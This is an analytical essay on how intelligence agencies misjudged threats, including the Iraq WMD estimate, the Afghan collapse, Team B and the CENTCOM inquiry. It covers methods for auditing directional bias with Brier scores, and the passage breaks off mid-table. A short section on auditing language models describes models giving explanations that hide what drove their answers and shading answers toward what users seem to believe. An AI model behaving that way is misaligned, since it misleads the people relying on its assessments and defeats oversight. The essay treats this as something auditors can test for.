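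The American agencies were fairly careful about Iraq's nuclear work through the 1990s. They thought Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material for a bomb, and in 1997 they admitted that they could not tell whether it had started. In December 2000 they still saw no major steps toward a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank, found their public assessments fairly reasonable until 2002. Early that year the agencies believed that war and inspections had destroyed most of Iraq's capacity, and that there was no direct evidence of remaining chemical or biological weapons, though some stocks could have survived.

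In the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, most of the agencies judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was "reconstituting its nuclear weapons program" and would probably have a weapon within the decade. They also wrote that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants to make them, and probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for these weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones. The WMD Commission wrote that almost the only thing the agencies got right was that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the UN's range limit.

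The nuclear judgment depended largely on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to import in 2001. The CIA and most other agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. CIA analysts replied that the rockets were a cover story. The commission wrote that the analysts by then had a theory that almost nothing could disprove, because they took both confirming and contradictory facts as support.

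Treating a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment was a mistake, because a search that finds nothing can never be a reason to raise the probability that a secret programme exists. Suppose an analyst puts that probability at 60% and thinks such a programme would escape detection 80% of the time. If a search then finds nothing, the probability should fall to about 55%. (The chance that a programme exists and escapes detection is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, the chance that there is no programme is 0.40, and 0.48 / 0.88 ≈ 0.55.) The better Iraq was at hiding a programme, the less the probability should fall.

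The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq had restarted its programme. It pointed to other purchases and to reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, some of them based on forged documents. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, though it allowed for a limited effort. When an assessor rejects the main evidence for a conclusion but keeps the conclusion, an auditor should suspect that the assessor reached it before weighing the evidence.

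Analysts had underestimated Iraq's weapons programs before 1991, which gave them a particular reason to keep believing in 2002 that it had hidden weapons. The National Intelligence Council later wrote that they worried "they may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991". This fear would explain the overestimate better than carelessness does, because careless analysts should err in both directions. It also means that the direction of one error is a poor guide to the direction of the next, since analysts may overcorrect and then accept weak evidence for the opposite view. Almost everything the agencies believed about Iraq's mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

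The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the estimates. It also thought the original suspicion reasonable, since only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew of some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy weapons. But it said the agencies should have been "less wrong" and franker about how little they knew. Even the search after the war left some questions unresolved. For example, Iraq had accepted lower-quality tubes for the same rockets while trying to buy better ones abroad, which the Iraq Survey Group attributed to bureaucracy and to engineers' fear of their superiors.

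British assessments of Libya in the same period were much more accurate. Libya renounced its secret weapons programmes in December 2003, and international inspectors, along with British and American experts, then checked what it declared. Most of the Joint Intelligence Committee's earlier judgments proved correct. The committee had better evidence on Libya than on Iraq, including detailed intelligence on the network that supplied Libya's nuclear equipment. Its errors on Iraq therefore don't show a general tendency to exaggerate secret weapons programmes.

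### Why readiness is harder to judge than numbers

In August 2021 the Afghan government listed about 300,000 soldiers and police, and the United States had spent nearly $90 billion on them over two decades. The Taliban took 33 of the country's 34 provinces in ten days. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), describes in detail the weaknesses that the headcount did not show.

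Even the headcount was partly fictional, because officials drew pay for "ghost soldiers" who existed only on paper. SIGAR estimated that about $300 million a year went to police whose existence nobody could verify. In 2005 the US military listed 34,000 Afghan police as trained, but only 3,900 had taken the basic eight-week course, and the rest had attended for two weeks. Some soldiers sold their ammunition, including to the Taliban. Middlemen who handed out pay in cash kept as much as half of some men's wages.

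Afghan forces depended on foreigners for maintenance and supply. The air force was not expected to sustain itself until at least 2030, and when the United States began withdrawing its maintenance contractors in May 2021, fewer aircraft could fly. The army could not move supplies by road quickly enough, so it needed those aircraft to deliver ammunition, food and water. An observer counting aircraft and stockpiles in July would have found most of what was there in April, but Afghan forces had lost the means to use them.

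Fighting is supposed to reveal such weaknesses, but the Afghan forces had spent years fighting with American help, including 7,423 airstrikes in 2019 alone. Their record was therefore a poor guide to how they would fight without that help.

The will to fight is harder still to observe, partly because each unit's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. If each garrison will hold out only while it believes that most of its neighbours will, all of them may look solid for years and then surrender within days once a few have done so. SIGAR describes a "domino effect" of this kind, in which districts fell through direct attacks and negotiated surrenders. Afghan officers told its investigators that morale had broken after February 2020, when the United States agreed with the Taliban to leave. An accurate survey of the soldiers' morale in 2019 could therefore have been useless by 2021.

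American measurements also made Afghan forces look better than they were. Between 2010 and 2013 the coalition changed its main rating scale for Afghan units four times. The lowest grade was first called "ineffective" and, within six months, "established". In August 2011 the highest grade was "independent with advisors". Raters were often judging their own work, under pressure to report progress. Until 2010 the ratings ignored leadership and corruption, and later ratings still failed to capture them.

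Officials differed in 2021 over Afghanistan's prospects. According to Task & Purpose's *Why Afghanistan's security forces collapsed*, President Joe Biden told reporters in July that it was "highly unlikely" that the Taliban would overrun the whole country. The intelligence agencies had been gloomier in April, when they reported that the Afghan forces were suffering setbacks and that the Taliban expected to win. As early as 2014 General Joseph Dunford, who commanded the coalition, had told senators that those forces would deteriorate without foreign troops and that "the only debate is the pace". Most professionals got the pace wrong. On 11 August 2021 an American defence official told reporters that Kabul could fall within 90 days, and it fell four days later.

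That error may have been about American policy rather than the Afghan army. In its 2022 interim report, SIGAR named the decision by two presidents to withdraw as the single most important factor in the collapse, according to the US broadcaster VOA. If so, a rating that assumed continued American support may have been roughly right, and the mistake was applying it to an army about to lose that support. This does not excuse the ratings that hid corruption and bad leadership. SIGAR's final report lists eight long-standing causes besides the six immediate ones, and the Pentagon disputed some of its conclusions. The official history is also unfinished, as lawmakers have given a bipartisan panel on the war more time to complete its work (Rahmati, 2026, *US Congress Extends Afghanistan War Commission's Mandate by One Year*).

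### Russia and Ukraine in February 2022

Six months after Kabul fell, American officials made the opposite mistake and underestimated Ukraine's army, which they had also helped to train. They had correctly warned for months that Russia would invade. But General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February 2022 that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian troops never took the city, and by early April they had withdrawn from the area around it.

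Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, call the expert judgments of the two armies "wildly at variance with reality" and find the experts' certainty just as remarkable. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion and What They're Still Missing* names The Economist, Foreign Affairs, RAND and The New York Times among those that published confident but mistaken analysis. Cohen and O'Brien recount that Western governments hesitated to send heavier weapons because they expected Ukraine to be unable to use them, or to lose before it could. If those governments had sent nothing, the forecast of a quick defeat might have come true and never been counted as an error.

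The Russian weaknesses were much like the Afghan ones. *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, a brief from CSIS, which also published Cohen and O'Brien's study, lists poor planning, serious logistical problems and low combat readiness. It also partly credits Ukraine's own efforts and Western aid. Most of these weaknesses are hard to see in a parade or a rehearsed exercise.

The error about Ukraine came at least partly from a faulty inference. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators in March 2022 that he had thought the Ukrainians were less ready than they should have been. "I questioned their will to fight," he said. "That was a bad assessment on my part." He had inferred their will to fight from how prepared they were, but people defending their homes may fight hard even when poorly prepared.

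French intelligence made a different mistake. The chief of the French defence staff, General Thierry Burkhard, said in March 2022 that his services had expected no invasion because conquering Ukraine would do Russia so much harm. They judged the harm correctly but wrongly assumed that the Kremlin expected it too. The Israelis had reasoned similarly about Egypt in 1973. An assessor who judges capability well can still misjudge intent by assuming that the adversary shares that judgement.

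Specialists on the Russian military began to answer their critics within weeks. War on the Rocks' *Start with the Political* (2022) concedes that many of them were shocked, but it traces the failure to Moscow's inaccurate assumptions and warns against sweeping conclusions about Russian military power. On this view, the opening weeks tested a bad plan more than they tested the army. The argument has some merit, because Russian forces later fought from prepared defences and held on to much of the territory they had seized. An auditor who judged the forecasts by the evidence of April 2022 would find a larger overestimate than one who waited until 2024. But the argument applies only to forecasts of what Russia could have done with a better plan. Those who said that Kyiv would fall in days were predicting what would happen, so they needed to account for the quality of Russia's planning.

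A later reply, The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), argues that wars are inherently hard to predict. That is a good reason to give wide ranges, but these forecasters were confident, and their errors were mostly in the same direction. Still, the errors concerned a single war, and most of the forecasters had relied on the same material and on each other, so their errors were no more independent than the low forecasts of Soviet missiles in the 1960s.

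### Overrating an ally and overrating an enemy

Overrating an enemy makes a threat look larger, and overrating an ally makes it look smaller. The table below sorts the cases so far by what the assessors misjudged and how the error changed the threat they perceived.

| Case | What they misjudged | Their estimate of it | Threat they perceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1973 | Enemies' intent to attack | Too low | Too low |
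| Iraq, 1990 | Enemy's nuclear progress | Too low | Too low |
| Iraq, 2002 | Enemy's weapons | Too high | Too high |
| Afghanistan, 2021 | Ally's fighting quality | Too high | Too low |
| Russia, 2022 | Enemy's fighting quality | Too high | Too high |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Partner's fighting quality | Too low | Too high |

The two errors of 2022 show why the sign of each error matters. Suppose an invader and a defender each have a true fighting strength of 100, and an analyst rates the invader at 140 and the defender at 60. The average error is zero, so an audit of strength ratings would find no bias. But the threat to the defender depends on the difference between the two strengths. The errors add up in that difference, so the analyst sees an 80-point advantage for the invader when the two sides are equal.

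An analyst who rates every army 40 points too high will compare any two of them correctly and go wrong only when asked about one army alone. A language model could have this bias if it had learned about armies mostly from their own publicity. Before scoring any answers, an auditor therefore has to write down whose safety is at stake in each question and which answers would mean more danger.

Three of these six errors overstated the threat and three understated it. This even split is weak evidence of whether the agencies were biased in one direction, because the list consists of famous failures rather than a sample of everything they judged.

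### The damage to Iran's nuclear sites

People eventually agreed on which way the estimate had missed in all of those cases, but they have not agreed about the damage from the American strikes of 22 June 2025 on three Iranian nuclear sites, Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Donald Trump said that night that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment facilities. Within days the press obtained a preliminary, low-confidence assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by only a few months. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, responded that new intelligence showed severe damage and that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. In July a Pentagon spokesman put the delay at one to two years, "probably closer to two".

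Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, said in late June that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. He and Ratcliffe could both have been right, because a country might need years to rebuild a large underground plant but only months to get a few centrifuges running somewhere else. Before the attacks Iran also had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, which a bomb programme could use if the stock survived and Iran could reach it.

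Inspections could settle some of this. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it still had not been able to inspect the bombed sites or verify what had happened to the stock. The United States and Israel began a new campaign of strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, so inspectors may now struggle to tell which attack caused any damage they find.

Even full access would leave the estimated length of the setback in doubt. A two-year setback means Iran would get a bomb two years later than it would have without the strikes, and nobody will observe what Iran would have done without them. Iran's leaders may also never have decided to build a bomb, in which case the strikes delayed only their ability to build one.

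The direction of bias is easy to get wrong here too, because overstating the damage means understating the remaining threat. Officials who want their operation to look successful have a reason to understate that threat, while those who want further strikes have a reason to overstate it. An auditor can't yet score any of these estimates as a whole, but can record what each one measured, its date and its stated confidence. The auditor can also score the parts that inspectors can check, such as how many centrifuges survived and where the uranium is.

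## How official inquiries look for bias, and what they miss

After intelligence failures like Israel's in 1973 or the Iraq estimate of 2002, governments usually order a post-mortem, in which reviewers who know the truth, or think they do, examine how the assessment went wrong. Most post-mortems set out to explain one mistake, but some of their methods can also show whether an organisation's mistakes tend to be in the same direction.

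### What investigators do

Investigators usually begin by working out what the analysts knew on each date. They collect every report that had arrived by then, set aside everything that came later, and trust written records over memories. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, recalls that the panel he led in 1976 first met on 25 August, but a memo written the day after the meeting, CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), gives the date as 18 August.

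Investigators then trace each judgment to its sources. A claim that appears in ten reports may come from one informant, as the claim about Iraq's mobile laboratories did. They can also compare successive drafts. If editors are only improving the writing, their changes should make the enemy look stronger about as often as weaker.

When agencies saw the same evidence, the evidence can't explain any difference between their conclusions. Comparing them therefore shows that one agency leans relative to another, though not which is closer to the truth. Interviews and surveys can reveal pressure that documents don't show, but they record only what people believe happened. A government can also give the evidence to a rival team and see whether it reaches a different conclusion.

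### Team B

By 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of business executives, retired officers and other prominent outsiders, thought the annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces understated the threat. It proposed that outside experts reassess the same evidence. The CIA's director, William Colby, resisted, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed in 1976. The agencies' own analysts were Team A. Separate outside teams studied Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and aims. "Team B" usually means the team on Soviet aims, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia.

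Team B had twelve weeks to produce its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (CIA, 1976), which states that the team's members were "deliberately selected" from experts known to take a more sombre view than the agencies. Pipes had asked whether to act as a judge or an advocate, and officials told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the estimate. He chose two members from the CIA's list of candidates and proposed the others himself, including the arms control expert Paul Nitze.

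Team B concluded that the agencies had relied too much on satellites and other technical sources and too little on what Soviet leaders and officers wrote. Instead, it said, analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, a mistake called mirror-imaging. Team B believed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, not just deter one, and that the threat might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

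Team B was partly right about the past, since the agencies had underestimated the growth of the Soviet ICBM force in the 1960s. Team B also found that in 1964 the agencies had expected a fleet of almost 900 medium bombers and tankers to shrink to between 290 and 510 by 1970, yet 650 remained in 1976. But its history of the estimates covered only 1962 to 1975, so it left out the missile gap overestimates from just before that period.

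Team B's forecasts were less successful. It expected the Soviets to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. They had deployed only 235, according to the Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, though that figure counts aircraft deployed rather than built. Team B also found it "difficult to understand" why the Soviets, after so much research, had not deployed a system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, and suggested that they might already have done so. Analysts later made the same mistake about Iraq's weapons. Team B had a better case when it objected that the agencies had ruled out Soviet success for ten years while admitting how little they knew about the research.

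The central claim, about Soviet aims, is harder to score. Soviet military writers did discuss how to win a nuclear war, as Pipes emphasises, but a general staff may plan to win a war that its government is desperate to avoid.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), supported outside review but found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the result. The two technical teams had worked better, with a real exchange of views. The committee also criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate such prominent opponents. Pipes recalls one of them sitting with his mouth open, unable to answer a question. He admits that senior officials, generals and professors would have intimidated the analysts even with a better case, so the debate was a poor test of the evidence.

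In Team B's defense, Pipes says that the estimates he read four years later were better in every respect. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified still affect American assessments. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the Senate committee had declined to decide which side was right, even though an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy. Wallop had a point, but in 1978 nobody could yet check most of the forecasts.

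Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose critics, because the purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading. He wrote that a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap. His example also shows the danger of choosing critics, because those doubters would probably have argued for lower numbers just as the official forecasts were becoming too low.

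A one-sided team shows how far a determined advocate can stretch the evidence, but not what is true. If Bush had also appointed a team of doves, the difference between the two reports would have shown how much the evidence left open to interpretation. The CIA was unsure what to make of the exercise, and an internal draft, CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), considered whether to discard the report or treat it as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction".

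### Central Command and the Islamic State

In June 2014 the Islamic State, a jihadist group, captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, and in August the United States began bombing the group. US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, ran the campaign, and its intelligence staff reported on its progress. In May 2015 one of its analysts complained that senior intelligence officers were imposing a "false narrative" in which Iraqi forces were doing well and the Islamic State was struggling. A second analyst made a similar complaint. If they were right, the reports were biased towards understating the threat.

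The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) describes an unusually thorough inquiry, in which investigators interviewed 120 witnesses and searched more than 17 million files. They found some of the edits that analysts had complained about, such as changing "flee" to "leave" and "slow progress" by Iraqi forces to "deliberate progress".

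Examples supplied by people who suspect bias can't show how common it is, so the investigators randomly sampled 140 of the 1,301 reports of the relevant types issued between May 2014 and September 2015. They found the first and final versions of 137 and compared them. They judged whether the overall tone had changed and counted the edits that made either side look stronger or weaker. The table below regroups their counts by whether each change made the campaign look better or worse.

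| What changed | Made the campaign look better | Made it look worse |
|---|---|---|
| Overall tone about the Islamic State | 5 reports | 9 reports |
| Overall tone about Iraqi forces | 8 reports | 6 reports |
| Individual edits about the Islamic State | 30 | 15 |
| Individual edits about Iraqi forces | 7 | 8 |

Individual edits made the Islamic State look weaker 30 times and stronger 15 times, which fits the complaint, while changes in overall tone went the other way, 9 to 5. The inspector general judged the 9-to-5 split statistically significant and the 30-to-15 split not. A simple calculation suggests the reverse. If every change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would occur less than 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 9 to 5 more than 40% of the time. The official test also allowed for the mix of report types, and several edits to one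 report may reflect a single editor's decision, so the 30-to-15 split is still some evidence, though weaker than it looks.

Five of the nine shifts towards portraying the Islamic State as stronger came between June and September 2014, before the main changes to the review process. From October onwards, 29 edits made the group look weaker and 13 made it look stronger.

The investigators also left newly added passages out of the comparison, because these might have reflected new intelligence, and they usually counted a rewritten paragraph as one change. Edits had changed the tone of 32 reports, but the investigators could tell who had made the changes in only nine and why in only one. More seriously, they found that some analysts had stopped submitting assessments they expected their leaders to dislike. Comparing a first draft with the final version will not reveal bias that was already in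 the draft.

The inspector general found no intentional or systematic distortion and no misconduct, though almost half of the analysts who gave an opinion believed that someone was skewing the intelligence. Officials elsewhere disagreed about whether Central Command was more optimistic than other agencies. One intelligence official working on the campaign thought most of the command's assessments were feasible but placed them towards the "most aspirational side of the spectrum". None of these officials called this distortion, but estimates that are each defensible and all near the same end of the range fit the pattern of directional bias.

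The House Joint Task Force (2016), made up of three Republican congressmen, had reached a harsher conclusion five months earlier. It compared Central Command's assessments of four campaigns in Iraq with those of other agencies and with what then happened. Central Command was consistently more positive than the other agencies and usually more optimistic than events justified. Its intelligence leaders often used reports from troops in the field to overrule analysts, and nobody interviewed could recall such reports making an assessment gloomier.

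The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The inspector general mainly asked whether leaders had distorted the intelligence, while the task force compared the finished product with outside benchmarks. The task force's approach is better for finding directional bias, which can arise without anyone distorting the intelligence, but its evidence was thinner. It interviewed only five analysts in person, besides several managers and senior leaders, and the Pentagon supplied only part of the material it requested. It also didn't publish a scoring method that others could repeat. Together, the inquiries suggest that Central Command leaned moderately towards optimism, but they don't show that anyone intended it.

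### What analysts leave out

RAND's *Has Trust in the U.S. Intelligence Community Eroded?*, a study for the Pentagon, suggests that the self-censorship at Central Command was not unusual. According to The Intercept, the study found that policymakers mostly introduce bias to minimise the appearance of dissent, while intelligence agencies tend to introduce it by censoring themselves. One former official described a "culture of fear" under President Trump. Another said that when the agencies were going to report Russian interference in an election, policymakers insisted on adding something about another country, such as Iran. The study also quotes John Gentry, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who said that under President Obama superiors told analysts to avoid terms that might prompt criticism of government policy. Gentry called leaving out unwelcome subjects "politicization by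 omission".

The researchers interviewed nearly a dozen current and former officials, enough to show that self-censorship happens but not how often. Verdict's *Who Trusts the Intelligence Community* (2024) criticizes the study for describing well-known sources of bias without answering the question in its title, whether trust has declined. The Intercept, citing the study, says that over 65% of respondents at Central Command in 2015 believed that someone had suppressed or distorted their analysis, but the two official inquiries, apparently describing the same survey, put the share at about 40%.

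If analysts mainly want to please their readers, the direction of their bias will depend on what those readers want. They will understate the enemy's strength for a government that wants its war to look successful, and overstate it for one that wants support for a confrontation. An auditor who averaged the errors over several governments might find no bias. It would be better to record what each government wanted to hear and check whether the estimates moved towards it.

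Investigators may now find it harder to get candid answers. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that American intelligence officers are learning from firings and withdrawn security clearances that they can protect their jobs only by staying silent.

### How post-mortems can mislead

People who know how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was easier to predict than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in experiments published in 1975. In one, people read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while those who were told the British had won gave it about 57%. People who had learned an outcome also judged different facts in the story to be important, and they were largely unaware of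 its effect on them. When Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, they still overestimated what they would have foreseen. In later work he found that warning people about the bias did little to reduce it.

Investigators can sort documents by date to exclude later information, but they still know which of a hundred warnings came true, so that one looks clearer to them than it did at the time. Having someone who does not know the outcome judge the reasoning partly corrects for this, but such a person is nearly impossible to find for events as famous as the Yom Kippur War.

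Inquiries also study failures far more often than successes. If analysts clung to one assumption in nine out of ten failures, but also in nine out of ten successes, the habit doesn't explain the failures. The British review of intelligence on Iraq was more careful than most because it also examined cases such as Libya, where the assessments had been largely right. The random sample at Central Command avoided the problem by including reports that nobody had complained about.

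Studying only failures can also make an unbiased agency look biased. A surprise attack almost always leads to an inquiry, but a false alarm often doesn't. An unbiased agency might make ten serious underestimates and ten equally serious overestimates. If eight of the underestimates lead to inquiries but only two of the overestimates do, someone who relied on the inquiries would think the agency underestimates threats four times as often as it overestimates them.

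Even a clear failure may not be evidence of bad reasoning. Robert Jervis argued that the inquiries into the Iraq estimate were too quick to infer bad analysis from a wrong answer. Saddam Hussein had run secret weapons programmes before, had obstructed inspectors, and seemed to be risking his rule to protect something. Jervis thought active programmes were the most plausible explanation of the evidence, and that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without reversing their conclusion. His case that the basic suspicion was reasonable is persuasive, and it means that one wrong estimate, however serious its consequences, is weak evidence of bias. An auditor needs many estimates on unrelated questions, because reasonable ones should err in both directions.

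Blame for one error can also push later estimates too far the other way. After 1991, the fear of missing another Iraqi weapons programme contributed to the overestimate of 2002. In November 1977, four years after the Yom Kippur War, the Israeli chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, publicly warned that Egyptian President Anwar Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem might be cover for another surprise attack. His caution was understandable, but it overestimated the threat, whereas Israel had underestimated it in 1973. Sadat came, and the two countries signed a peace treaty sixteen months later.

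Something similar may have happened after Team B. The agencies were already overrating the accuracy of the new Soviet missiles, and after 1976 they overrated it further. Criticism for underestimating the Soviet Union in general may have contributed to the change.

### Applying the methods to a model

A language model makes some of this work easier, because an auditor can give it the same file thousands of times. To trace a judgment to its sources, the auditor can remove one informant's report and run the model again. If the average estimated chance of an attack falls from 60% to 25%, the judgment depends heavily on that informant. Nobody can do this with analysts, who can't forget what they have read. The test requires an exact copy of the file, the instructions and the version of the model, since a later version may answer differently.

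Auditors can also compare drafts of AI assessments, and saved versions could show whether a bias came from the model or from the officer who edited its work. At Central Command, the records were usually too poor to establish who had made a change. A model may also do something roughly like self-censorship by adjusting its answer to what the user seems to believe. An auditor can look for this by changing the request while keeping the evidence the same.

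The interviews used in official inquiries don't transfer well to AI models, because a model's explanation of its judgment may not describe what produced it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct option was always labelled A. This made the models more likely to answer A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. An auditor should therefore treat a model's stated reason as a hypothesis, and test it by changing the fact the model cites and checking whether the answer changes.

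An auditor can easily create rival teams with AI models by prompting one copy for the case that an adversary will attack and another for the case that it won't. But two copies of the same model share any bias they learned in training. Models from different developers make better rivals, though they may have been trained on much of the same text.

Overcorrection may be easier to catch in a model than in people. After a model misses an attack, its developer might retrain it, or an agency might add an instruction never to understate a threat. An auditor can then run the old and new versions on the same random sample of past files, including quiet cases that drew no complaints. If the new version raises its estimates for adversaries that showed no sign of preparing an attack, the change has probably introduced a new bias.

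## Scoring many forecasts against outcomes

An auditor can collect every forecast an organisation makes and score each one once its outcome is known. This includes forecasts that drew no complaints, whereas inquiries begin with a mistake that somebody has noticed. Each forecast needs a probability, and an event clear enough for people to agree on whether it happened.

### The formulas

Take an analyst who gives a 70% chance that a ceasefire will collapse within six months. Write the forecast as f = 0.7, and the outcome as o = 1 if the ceasefire collapses and o = 0 if it holds. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome over N forecasts:

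B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

This forecast scores 0.09 if the ceasefire collapses and 0.49 if it holds, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

To see where a score comes from, sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. Group k contains nₖ forecasts with the probability fₖ, and a share oₖ of its events happened. Across all groups, the share that happened is ō. The Brier score then splits into three parts:

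B = V − D + C

V = ō(1 − ō)

D = (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)²

C = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²

V is the uncertainty of the questions, which the forecaster can't change. D is discrimination, which is higher when events given high probabilities happen much more often than events given low ones. C is the calibration error, which is zero when 10% of the events rated at 10% happen, 75% of those rated at 75%, and so on.

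All of these quantities are squares, so none of them has a direction. The mean signed error does:

E = (1/N) Σ (f − o)

Directional bias (E) is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened. It is part of the Brier score (B), because B = E² + S², where S is the standard deviation of the individual errors. But it usually adds little to the score. A bias of 5 percentage points adds only 0.0025. Because E is squared, two forecasters with the same Brier score can also lean in opposite directions.

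### Canadian forecasts with numbers attached

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, applied these formulas to forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit between March 2005 and December 2011. The finished reports expressed likelihood only in words, but in the internal versions analysts also wrote a number from a fixed scale of 0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 or 10 chances in ten. One forecast, for example, called it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide on an offensive war in the next six months. Analysts gave no number to words such as "could" and "might", which they considered too vague.

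Two outside experts judged whether each event had happened. They agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both checked. Of 2,315 forecasts, 372 had no number and another 381 had no clear outcome. Mandel and Barnes dropped these and 48 others, leaving 1,514, about two-thirds.

The analysts did very well. Their forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, which is 0.240 for uncertainty, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for calibration error. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes (discrimination divided by uncertainty), compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The comparison is a little unfair to Tetlock's experts, because the Canadian analysts mostly chose the events they forecast, and some of these may have been easy.

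Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they rated as likely happened more often than they said, and events they rated as unlikely happened less often, by an average of 7.6 points. The gap was wider on hard questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspect the analysts were habitually cautious because they had to defend their judgments to sceptical managers and readers.

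They also showed that an organisation could correct the fault afterwards by moving each forecast further from one half, so that 7.5 chances in ten became 9 and 9 became 10. This cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 points to 4.6. But they warned against copying the correction without first studying one's own forecasts. Readers may also have learned to treat the old forecasts as too timid, and would then adjust the corrected ones a second time. Anyone who subtracts a measured directional bias from a threat assessment would run the same two risks.

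*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed roughly a decade of this Canadian research. It again found high accuracy and significant underconfidence, whether or not analysts had attached numbers to their forecasts. However, accuracy fell substantially when readers interpreted the probability words for themselves. If an analyst writes "unlikely" to mean 25% and a minister takes it to mean 10%, the minister may underestimate a threat that the analyst judged correctly. An auditor who has only the published words is therefore measuring the analyst's judgment combined with a reader's interpretation.

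### American reports without numbers

Most intelligence reports give no numerical probabilities, so researchers have tried to infer them. For *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (2010), a study from the research organisation MITRE, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman asked five reviewers to read each report and state the probability it implied for particular events. Other experts, who had not seen the forecasts, then judged what had happened. One sentence in an American estimate on Iraq described outside actors as "not likely to be a major driver of violence". The reviewers read this as a 70 to 85% chance that outsiders would not be a major driver, with an average of 79%. By one expert's judgment of events, this forecast was wrong, and another expert could not answer.

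The method gave usable results for 144 events. Of the 34 events with an inferred probability of 80%, 28 happened, and of the 15 at 60%, 7 did. At six of the seven probability levels with at least five events, events happened less often than the reports implied. A tendency to overestimate the chance that things will happen fits this pattern better than slight overconfidence, which is how Lehner and colleagues describe it. Overconfidence should make events with probabilities below 50% happen *more* often than forecast, but these also happened less often. The result is little evidence about American agencies, because eight of the ten reports came from the private publishers STRATFOR and Jane's.

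The study bears on the paradox of warning, in which a good warning prevents the event it predicts and so looks wrong. Lehner and colleagues saw no sign of this in their data, since the forecasts were reasonably well calibrated. They suggest measuring the effect by having independent judges sort forecasts by whether they clearly influenced events, may have, or clearly did not, and then comparing the groups' errors. This seems worth doing, though an intelligence agency's warnings influence governments more than a subscription newsletter's do.

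A more basic weakness of inferred probabilities is that they may reflect the beliefs of whoever infers them. In a 2018 study, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner had five analysts infer forecasts on 99 questions from American intelligence reports. The inferred forecasts scored 0.252, about the same as answering 50% every time, and were too high on average. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, reanalysed the data. The analysts had first given their own forecasts on the same questions, and these correlated strongly with the forecasts they inferred from the reports (r = 0.52). Their own forecasts were also too high, so the apparent bias could come from the analysts as much as from the reports. An auditor who used a language model to extract probabilities from old reports would have the same problem, since the model's prior expectations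 might influence its estimates.

### A lean that cancels itself out

In the Canadian study, the average forecast and the share of events that happened differed by only about 0.6 percentage points. This small difference does not rule out directional bias, because some forecasts said that something would happen and others that it would not, and an event that happened could be good or bad news.

Suppose an auditor has 100 resolved forecasts. Half concern attacks and half concern ceasefires, and the assessor is 10 points too gloomy about both.

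| Question | Forecasts | Average forecast | Share that happened | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
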